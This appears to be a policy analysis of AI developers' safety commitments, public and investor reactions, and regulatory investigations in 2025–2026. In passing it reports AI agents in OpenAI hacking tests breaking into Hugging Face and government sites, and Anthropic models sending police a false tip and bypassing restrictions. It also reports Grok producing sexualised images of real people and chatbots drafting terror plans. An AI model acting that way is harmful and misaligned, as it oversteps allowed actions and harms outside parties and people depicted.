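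The experts who graded the companies objected strongly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta has retreated from its own. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts mainly worried that if every developer may relax its rules when a rival is careless, the least careful company sets the standard for all. They want pauses to be unconditional.

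The formal models only partly support that demand. As in the six-developer example, an unconditional promise can encourage free-riding. But a threat to stop cooperating works only on a developer that cares whether the others are careful. The Institute found little evidence that xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral engage with the most extreme risks, and a threat by OpenAI to become less careful is unlikely to make such companies more careful. The threat might work better among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all say they take these risks seriously.

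Developers might do better to agree jointly on a conditional pause than to each write their own exceptions. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law may deter them from doing so even when cooperation would clearly be beneficial, and even if the fear is unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. A company can publish its own conditional policy without agreeing anything with anyone else, which may be part of its appeal.

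### Why the leaders weakened their promises

Most of the leading companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and 2024, but by mid-2026 the four best-graded companies had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. This is what one would expect from conditional cooperators who see that others aren't contributing. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also abandoned earlier bans on military applications and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work.

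However, the companies might have retreated even if all their rivals had been careful. A promise to pause at a certain level of danger is easy to keep while models are far below that level, but by 2026 models were much closer to it, so the promise would have been hard to keep. The published policies don't show whether companies changed them after a particular rival behaved carelessly or after their own models approached a limit. Companies also have a reason to blame their rivals, since that sounds better than admitting that a promise has become too hard to keep.

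The companies also expanded some of their commitments. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used inside the company. Anthropic committed to outside audits, and Meta published a more detailed framework in April 2026. Anthropic also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result. The developers seem to have weakened their most demanding promise while adding less demanding ones, though the lost contract shows that at least one of them sometimes accepted a real loss alone.

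Anthropic and OpenAI both later showed restraint after giving themselves permission not to, which makes the wording of these policies look less important. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and held back the release of new ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no particular safety problem had forced the company to postpone training. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

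Promises still matter because rivals can rely on them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies' expectations of each other can determine whether they pace themselves or race. A company that delays an AI model at its own discretion gives its rivals little reason to expect another delay next year.

Anthropic now also sets itself goals with deadlines. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic meets a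 deadline, but the company chooses its own goals and also judged for itself whether the automated system was good enough.

### Whether criticism leads companies to publish

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. Journalists and researchers complained, and Google published one about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental and said a report would follow, so the complaints may only have sped up publication. Critics then said the report had too little detail.

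xAI was slower. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline in May for the final version. Watchdogs pointed this out, but the final version is dated 20 August. By then xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires a framework. Either the criticism or the code could explain why xAI finally finished the document, and both may have played a part.

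In both cases the company had already promised to publish, and critics could point to a specific missing document. Criticism is probably most effective in such cases, because the company can't plausibly deny the failure and can easily correct it. It is much harder to show that a published report leaves out an important test. Criticism may also lead a company to publish a document without making its conduct safer, as the experts' low opinion of xAI's framework suggests.

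OpenAI made new promises of this kind in 2025. According to The Decoder, it planned to publish two reports with every new model, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. OpenAI announced this shortly after news reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. It may have been responding to criticism, or it may have decided on the reports earlier, since a company can take months to write such a policy.

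The law is a clearer explanation for some publications. In May 2026, OpenAI released a document explaining how its practices fit California's new law on frontier AI and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute also links five companies' fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in US and EU law. Z.ai, by contrast, received a poor grade in December 2025 and still had no framework six months later, despite its promise in Seoul. These cases suggest that legal deadlines have done more than bad publicity to make companies publish, although the companies facing new laws are also the ones journalists watch most closely.

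The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. As evidence, he said that there was little interest at first but more than half of the companies now answer it. Participation has grown since the early editions, but it has stopped rising. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the winter survey. In the summer of 2026, five of nine answered. Meta answered the summer survey and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in the winter but not in the summer, and fell from fourth to seventh.

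These changes don't show whether the index affects what companies do. Meta had new leaders as well as new legal duties, and either could explain its improvement. xAI may have stopped answering because it disliked its earlier grades, or because it had less to report. If low grades discourage companies from answering, the index will lose information about the companies that most need scrutiny.

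## Surveys and market data on whether the public punishes developers

A low safety grade hurts a developer only if customers, employees or investors act on it. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI companies to be more careful, but answering a poll doesn't commit them to act on that view. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 is better evidence, because it gave people a reason to leave one developer for another, and some did.

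### What people tell pollsters

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online in September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into another company. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. About 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 percent thought it would be a bad thing. Respondents were also asked whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the rest of the world mattered more, and 73 percent chose the former and 23 percent the latter.

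The size of the majority varies with the question's wording. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Support may have been higher than in the Reuters poll because Gallup's question offered rules that protect people's data and mentioned slower progress only as a side effect. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports from a survey of 2,051 adults that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, which conflicts with slowing down if China doesn't slow down too.

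Support for regulation is broad. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. The institute is an advocacy group, though it presented voters with the case against regulation before they chose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent would require companies to publish their safety test results. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

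People trust the companies much less. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. That question covers any business that uses AI, not only developers.

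None of these questions involves comparing developers. Someone who distrusts every AI company equally has no reason to prefer the careful one, so this kind of distrust is more likely to lead people to punish the whole industry than an individual developer.

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI either. In the Pew surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although a change in the question may explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults that found a similar pattern. In about a year, the share who use AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share who trust AI-generated information most of the time stayed at about 21 percent. Some people may need AI for their work, and others may think that one person's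 boycott would change nothing, which is second-order free-riding.

Researchers can get closer to real behaviour with choice experiments, in which people pick between products that differ in price, ability and safety. The choices show how much extra people would pay for a safer product, but participants usually don't have to spend the money. Switching between real AI products looks easy, though. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of fairly tech-savvy users, 170 active users had an average of 2.8 AI assistants each. These users could easily leave a careless developer, but they could also start using a careful developer's assistant while keeping the ones they already have.

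### The dispute over military use

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was insisting that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic already supplied the department but refused two uses, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The first was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, because Amodei considered current AI too unreliable for them.

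The department threatened to stop using Claude, force Anthropic to remove the restrictions, and designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. It announced the designation on 27 February, and within hours OpenAI had its own contract with the department.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it accepted "all lawful purposes" but barred the department from using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared employees involved. It argued that these terms gave better protection than Anthropic's original contract. But the first version of the surveillance clause covered only "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026),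 that left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, which was much of what worried Amodei.

This dispute was about limits on how a customer may use AI, so it is only a proxy for how the public would treat a developer that skips tests or releases a model too early. The situations are similar because one company gave up business to keep a restriction and a competitor took that business. Whether OpenAI was free-riding is debatable, since it says it insisted on the same limits and asked the department to offer its terms to every developer.

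### How many customers left

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews of the app rose by 775 percent. US downloads of Claude rose by 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

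The boycott was probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Sensor Tower didn't report the number of deletions, so a fourfold increase could still be small. After the weekend, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2 percent below the previous week. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), but it had begun in January, before the contract. Even if all the signatories had used ChatGPT every week and then quit, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users.

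Claude's gains look dramatic partly because its audience was small. Lee reports that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if 1 percent of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent.

People had other reasons to switch. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements that mocked ChatGPT's introduction of ads, and Claude had entered the US App Store's top ten by 13 February, as 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* (2026) reports. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that some critics also mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump. Some of the anger was therefore about party politics, and such anger may not help a developer that practises restraint on a less political issue.

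### How long the shift lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by 9 March, so Claude's lead lasted about nine days. But that ranking mainly reflects new downloads. The number of people who use an app every day is a better sign of whether customers stayed. The analytics firm Apptopia tracked Claude's share of daily US users of the main chatbot apps:

| Month | Claude's share of daily US users |
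|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3% |
| February 2026 | about 4% |
| March 2026 | 10% |
| July 2026 | 16.6% |
| August 2026 | 14.4% |

The March figure comes from the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and the latest figures come from the September edition, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). New downloads in August were 57 percent below their March peak, but Claude still had a much larger share of daily users than before the dispute.

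It is hard to say how much of this growth the dispute caused, because Claude's share had already more than doubled between December and February. Card data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) show consumer spending on Claude starting to rise sharply around the end of 2025. Other card data, from about 28 million US consumers, show the number of paying Claude customers growing by roughly 75 percent between January and June, with gains continuing after a jump in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The dispute probably introduced many people to Claude, but most of those who kept paying presumably found it useful.

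The effect on ChatGPT is even less clear. Fortune (2026) reported before the dispute that ChatGPT's share of the app market had fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January, or about 2 percentage points a month. By March it was 38.7 percent, a fall of about 3.3 points a month. The decline may have sped up, but Claude's growth would have reduced ChatGPT's share even if no users had left ChatGPT.

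In May, 65.8 percent of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3 percent in January. The June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) concludes that Claude was not taking mobile consumers from ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's daily users had fallen by 12 percent since January. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor who studies these apps, similarly says in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" in the weeks after the boycott, while Anthropic's rose a lot.

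Customers therefore seem to have rewarded Anthropic more than they punished OpenAI. As in the six-developer example, a large enough reward can support restraint as well as a sanction can. But Anthropic earned this reward in a public fight with the government that made headlines for days, and a developer that spends an extra month on testing can't expect the same attention.

### What OpenAI changed

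OpenAI revised the contract within three days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the department, and on 2 March OpenAI published new language that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios reported the next day that the two sides had not yet signed the new language.

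This is some of the best evidence for the fourth link, a developer changing course after backlash. The change directly addressed critics' complaints. But OpenAI gave up little, since it kept the contract and the department said it had never intended to carry out mass surveillance. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, and outsiders will struggle to check whether the department complies.

OpenAI responded before it could have known how many subscribers would leave for good, so lost revenue can hardly explain why it acted so quickly. Altman first admitted in a message to employees that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", so he may have worried about them at least as much as about customers.

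The government, meanwhile, penalised the company that had refused. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March that it was a supply chain risk, and says the designation affected only customers who used Claude directly in contracts with the department. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, had expected it to limit Anthropic's growth, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, called it "attempted corporate murder" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Claude's consumer business grew anyway, but a developer that sees the government's response can't be sure that it would benefit from restraint. Officials punished a refusal that consumers rewarded, much as players in some public-goods games punish the people who contribute most.

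### Pressure from employees

Leading researchers are harder for a developer to replace than subscribers, so the recruits in Amodei's "Race to the Top" could put real pressure on rivals. Amodei thinks the effect is strongest when the market leader sets the example, but he concedes that a careful company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, worries that insincere praise from recruits will give other companies a false impression of how much a practice matters for hiring. A false impression could still improve safety for a while. A rival might adopt the practice to attract researchers, then drop it when hiring doesn't get any easier. Mowshowitz himself thinks the effects are usually good.

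Amodei's evidence has other gaps. He describes people who accepted Anthropic's offers, not those who turned them down for higher pay or fewer restrictions elsewhere. He also says that rivals became interested in a practice, not that they adopted it. A rival would probably start with practices that are cheap and easy to advertise. Testing the claim properly would require data on hiring, pay and departures. If safety matters to researchers, a developer that weakens a commitment should lose more of them to other laboratories than it did before, and more than developers that keep their commitments.

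Resignations can attract a lot of attention, but they don't always happen at the least careful company. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic had received the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a few months earlier. Someone with this fear may object to all frontier development, however careful the developer. Companies known for safety may also attract more of the people who eventually resign over safety concerns. When they leave, the company loses some of the employees most likely to argue for restraint.

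Employees can also support a developer without changing jobs. On 9 March, more than 30 AI industry workers filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against its designation. Filing a brief is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, though it can still annoy an employer that wants government contracts.

### Pressure from investors

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses an event study to track share prices around AI model releases, much as Barnett and King did around chemical accidents. It sorts listed companies by how strongly their share prices respond to AI developments. When Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI released a major model, the most responsive companies gained 1.7 percentage points more than the least responsive ones over about a week. Adjusting for other influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9 points, which was only weakly significant.

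The study covers releases rather than accidents, and portfolios of many companies rather than the developers alone. Still, it suggests that investors reward progress in AI, so a developer's investors may dislike a delayed release even if they approve of safety in principle.

Cyberattacks on ordinary companies are a rough stand-in for AI incidents. Share prices seem to show statistically significant falls after an attack under the usual calculations, but *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) finds that most of that significance disappears after a correction to the estimates of uncertainty. The falls remain significant for some attacks, including data breaches and attacks on health companies. This fits the finding by Karpoff and his co-authors that investors react more to harm to customers than to harm to outsiders.

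Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly before November 2026, so an event study can't show how the stock market would have reacted to its earlier conduct. Google and Meta have long been listed, but their advertising businesses are so large that a moderate AI incident might barely move their shares. Changes in a private company's valuation are also hard to interpret, because the valuation can rise after an incident and still be lower than it would have been without one.

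Investors also watch how many people use a product. Apptopia reports that daily US use of the main chatbot apps, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, fell in June, July and August 2026 and ended 13.9 percent below its May peak. The July intrusion by OpenAI's agents can't have started a decline that began in June, though it may have contributed. Claude lost 7 percent of its daily users in August, so OpenAI's bad publicity did not benefit all its rivals. Summer holidays could explain some of these losses.

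Apptopia also cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would list public antipathy towards its product and its data centres as a risk to the business. It mentions a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. People who object to the noise or electricity use of data centres will oppose a careful developer's as much as a careless one's.

### Whether the penalty exceeds the savings

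OpenAI said in early 2026 that it had more than 50 million subscribers. If each paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $1 billion a month. Suppose OpenAI could earn 10 percent more for two months by releasing a model without waiting for extra tests, a gain of $200 million. If 2.5 million subscribers cancelled in protest, it would lose $50 million a month, so they would have to stay away for four months to offset the gain. If they all came back after nine days, the time ChatGPT took to return to the top of the App Store, the loss would be about $15 million.

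The price and the 10 percent are assumptions, and counting every signature on the QuitGPT petition as a cancelled subscription almost certainly exaggerates the boycott's size. But the calculation shows why the boycott's length matters so much. It leaves out customers who would have joined later but chose a competitor instead, and a rapidly growing company may lose more from them than from cancellations.

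Some restraint costs more than the $200 million in this example. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though the figure is his own and the decision was partly about national security.

A bad reputation among researchers could cost a developer just as much. If it had to pay 2,000 technical employees an extra $100,000 a year each to join or stay, it would spend an extra $200 million every year until its reputation improved. This may be why a rival's executives can still care about a safety practice that few customers have heard of.

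Business customers could impose the largest penalty, but the consumer data barely cover them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes that the card data exclude Anthropic's important business customers, and phone app rankings also miss most of what companies do with AI. A developer could lose more revenue if a few large companies moved their work elsewhere than if thousands of angry subscribers cancelled, though many companies have built software around its models and would find it hard to switch.

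## What authorities have done to individual developers

Governments can impose far greater losses on a careless developer than its customers can. Since January 2026, officials in several countries have investigated frontier developers, usually after a visible failure. These officials have changed some companies' conduct, but they have been slow to reach verdicts in the main investigations.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

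In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over about a week. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so the 2 percent figure is rough.

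*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. It also reports that Grok's safety team apparently had only two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess its risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentions Grok, and one rates the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". A lawsuit claims that xAI left out guardrails that are standard in the industry, which would mean that xAI avoided a burden its rivals had accepted.

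Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January about Grok's role in generating sexualized deepfakes and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*) and then opened its own investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time in January.

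X has faced few consequences from the investigations so far. Ofcom announced in October 2026 that it would decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. In December, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as open. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, such as misleading blue checkmarks.

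xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, changed Grok much faster than the regulators reached a decision. In January it stopped people from using the standalone Grok service to make images of real people in revealing clothes. Later it also blocked UK users from making pornographic images there. Ofcom says both changes followed its discussions with the company, although a gap in the law had prevented it from investigating images made on that service. A regulator can therefore sometimes get results with powers it doesn't yet have, as the models of regulatory threats suggest, though the blocks in Asia and the bad publicity may have mattered more.

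The improvement was also incomplete. The restriction on pornography applies only to UK internet addresses. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Other companies face new rules because of Grok. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). On the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A developer whose models already refuse such requests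 will have some paperwork to do but little else to change, and careless competitors can no longer legally serve the customers it turns away.

### The alleged breach of California's SB 53

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

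OpenAI did not withdraw the model. Fortune reported at the time that California's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state proved a breach, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, far less than a leading developer can earn from a new model.

The allegation might still affect how other developers write their frameworks. Critics can check whether a company has kept a promise of specific safeguards, but it is much harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise of "appropriate" ones. SB 53 penalises broken promises, so a developer can lower its legal risk either by being more careful or by promising less.

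### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI's systems also interfered with the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Втручання у держресурси США*.

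This was not a clear case of free-riding. OpenAI was running the kind of test that safety advocates want developers to run, and a company that never tested its agents' hacking skills could not have had this accident. But OpenAI had evidently done too little to contain the agents, and an outside company was harmed as a result.

Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Members of Congress have since proposed mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they have not agreed on which to adopt. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says that Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to subpoena,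 from 3 January 2027.

OpenAI imposed most of the immediate consequences on itself. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. Pressure from officials was only part of the reason for the pause, since OpenAI probably also wanted to prevent another intrusion. A Senate inquiry cannot fine a company, but it can make executives explain themselves in public and can lead to a law.

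RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests in July, after OpenAI admitted the intrusion. Anthropic then found incidents of its own. One company's embarrassment can therefore make another more careful, even without a penalty.

### Companies that report their own incidents

Anthropic published some of these incidents on 9 October. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Other models had exploited simple software flaws or bypassed restrictions on public data. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

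Anthropic said the incidents had minimal effects, and the police had treated the tip as spam. The White House nevertheless called the incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The same day, officials announced that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the new requirement directly to Anthropic's report.

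A company that had never looked for such incidents would have had nothing to report that day. Suppose a developer loses 10 in legal work and bad publicity if it discloses an incident, and 30 if it hides the incident and somebody finds out. If the chance of being found out is one in five, a developer that hides the incident loses 6 on average. Disclosure would be the better choice only if the loss from a discovered cover-up were above 50. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may lose even less, since nobody can prove that it hid something it never knew.

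Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against this pessimistic view. It published its October report nine days after news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, so the investigation did not stop it from disclosing incidents. But it may have expected the incidents to become public anyway, because the Philadelphia police announced the false tip the same day. Google, by contrast, disclosed its Gemini model's May intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them.

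A reporting duty helps most when officials can check whether companies comply. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Its head, Jay Clayton, says it is considering mandatory reporting, and it has 120 days to make recommendations. It could also recommend that developers review their test records regularly and that companies receive lighter penalties if they report promptly.

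### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026. The investigation became public on 30 September, a day after six companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices across the industry.

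In mid-October the FTC sent its first formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC wants records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC will send demands to other organisations.

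Whatever the FTC concludes, both companies will have to pay legal fees and spend executives' time answering its demands. A fine is less certain, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order against the practice, then fines the company if it breaks the order. Anthropic has restricted some of its models' internet access during testing, but it did so before these demands arrived, after finding its own incidents.

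The FTC's investigation covers the industry, but its first demands went to the two companies with the best safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Their systems had been involved in well-known incidents, so the FTC had good reason to start with them. Under the law on deception, the FTC also has more to examine at companies that advertise their caution, although it can call a developer's conduct unfair if the developer takes too few precautions.

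The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they direct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody. Liability would give developers a reason to contain their tests better, but also to run fewer of them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. A company that wants to cooperate on safety may therefore face suspicion from the agency that investigates its accidents.

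### What the laws can impose on a holdout

A developer can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, but it can't refuse to obey a law in a market where it sells its models. The main penalties are:

| Law | Penalties available from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
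| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law caps the risk a model may pose. A holdout must explain its approach to safety in public, but that approach can be fairly undemanding. Congress has not decided whether a federal law should override these and other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315.

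The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost a developer much more than a fine.

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could gain €200 million by releasing a model without further tests. A maximum fine of 3 percent would be €600 million, which would deter the developer only if it thought the chance of receiving that fine was above one in three. A maximum of 7 percent would be €1.4 billion, and a chance above one in seven would be enough. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain, so the state laws depend on the bad publicity from a public violation to deter such a developer.

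### Visible harm and hidden free-riding

Most of these cases began with harm that outsiders could see. Users posted Grok's images in public, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The exception is the dispute over SB 53, in which the Midas Project objected to missing safeguards without pointing to anyone who had been hurt. It could do so only because OpenAI had published its framework and a report on the model.

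A developer that skips precautions can therefore avoid all these sanctions if it is lucky, while a careful but unlucky one cannot. Penalties for harm still give developers some reason to be careful, since precautions make harm less likely. But a developer can neglect safety for years before a rare disaster happens, and fines then have the same limits as liability.

Officials can test the models themselves instead of waiting for an accident. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, secretly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan terrorist attacks in the US. All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, Maggie Hassan, is preparing hearings.

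These tests found a danger before anyone was harmed, but they don't show which developer had done least to prevent it. Two of the systems produced plans for bombings and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, so the results are hard to compare. All four companies will probably face scrutiny. Officials could instead give every model the same tests and publish the results, which would show customers and legislators whether some developers deserved more blame than others.

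### Too weak or too harsh

Europe's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, supports the complaint that enforcement is too weak. The Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined X after a two-year investigation. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is now challenging that fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department. If governments protect their own companies from foreign regulators, a holdout may expect to pay even less.

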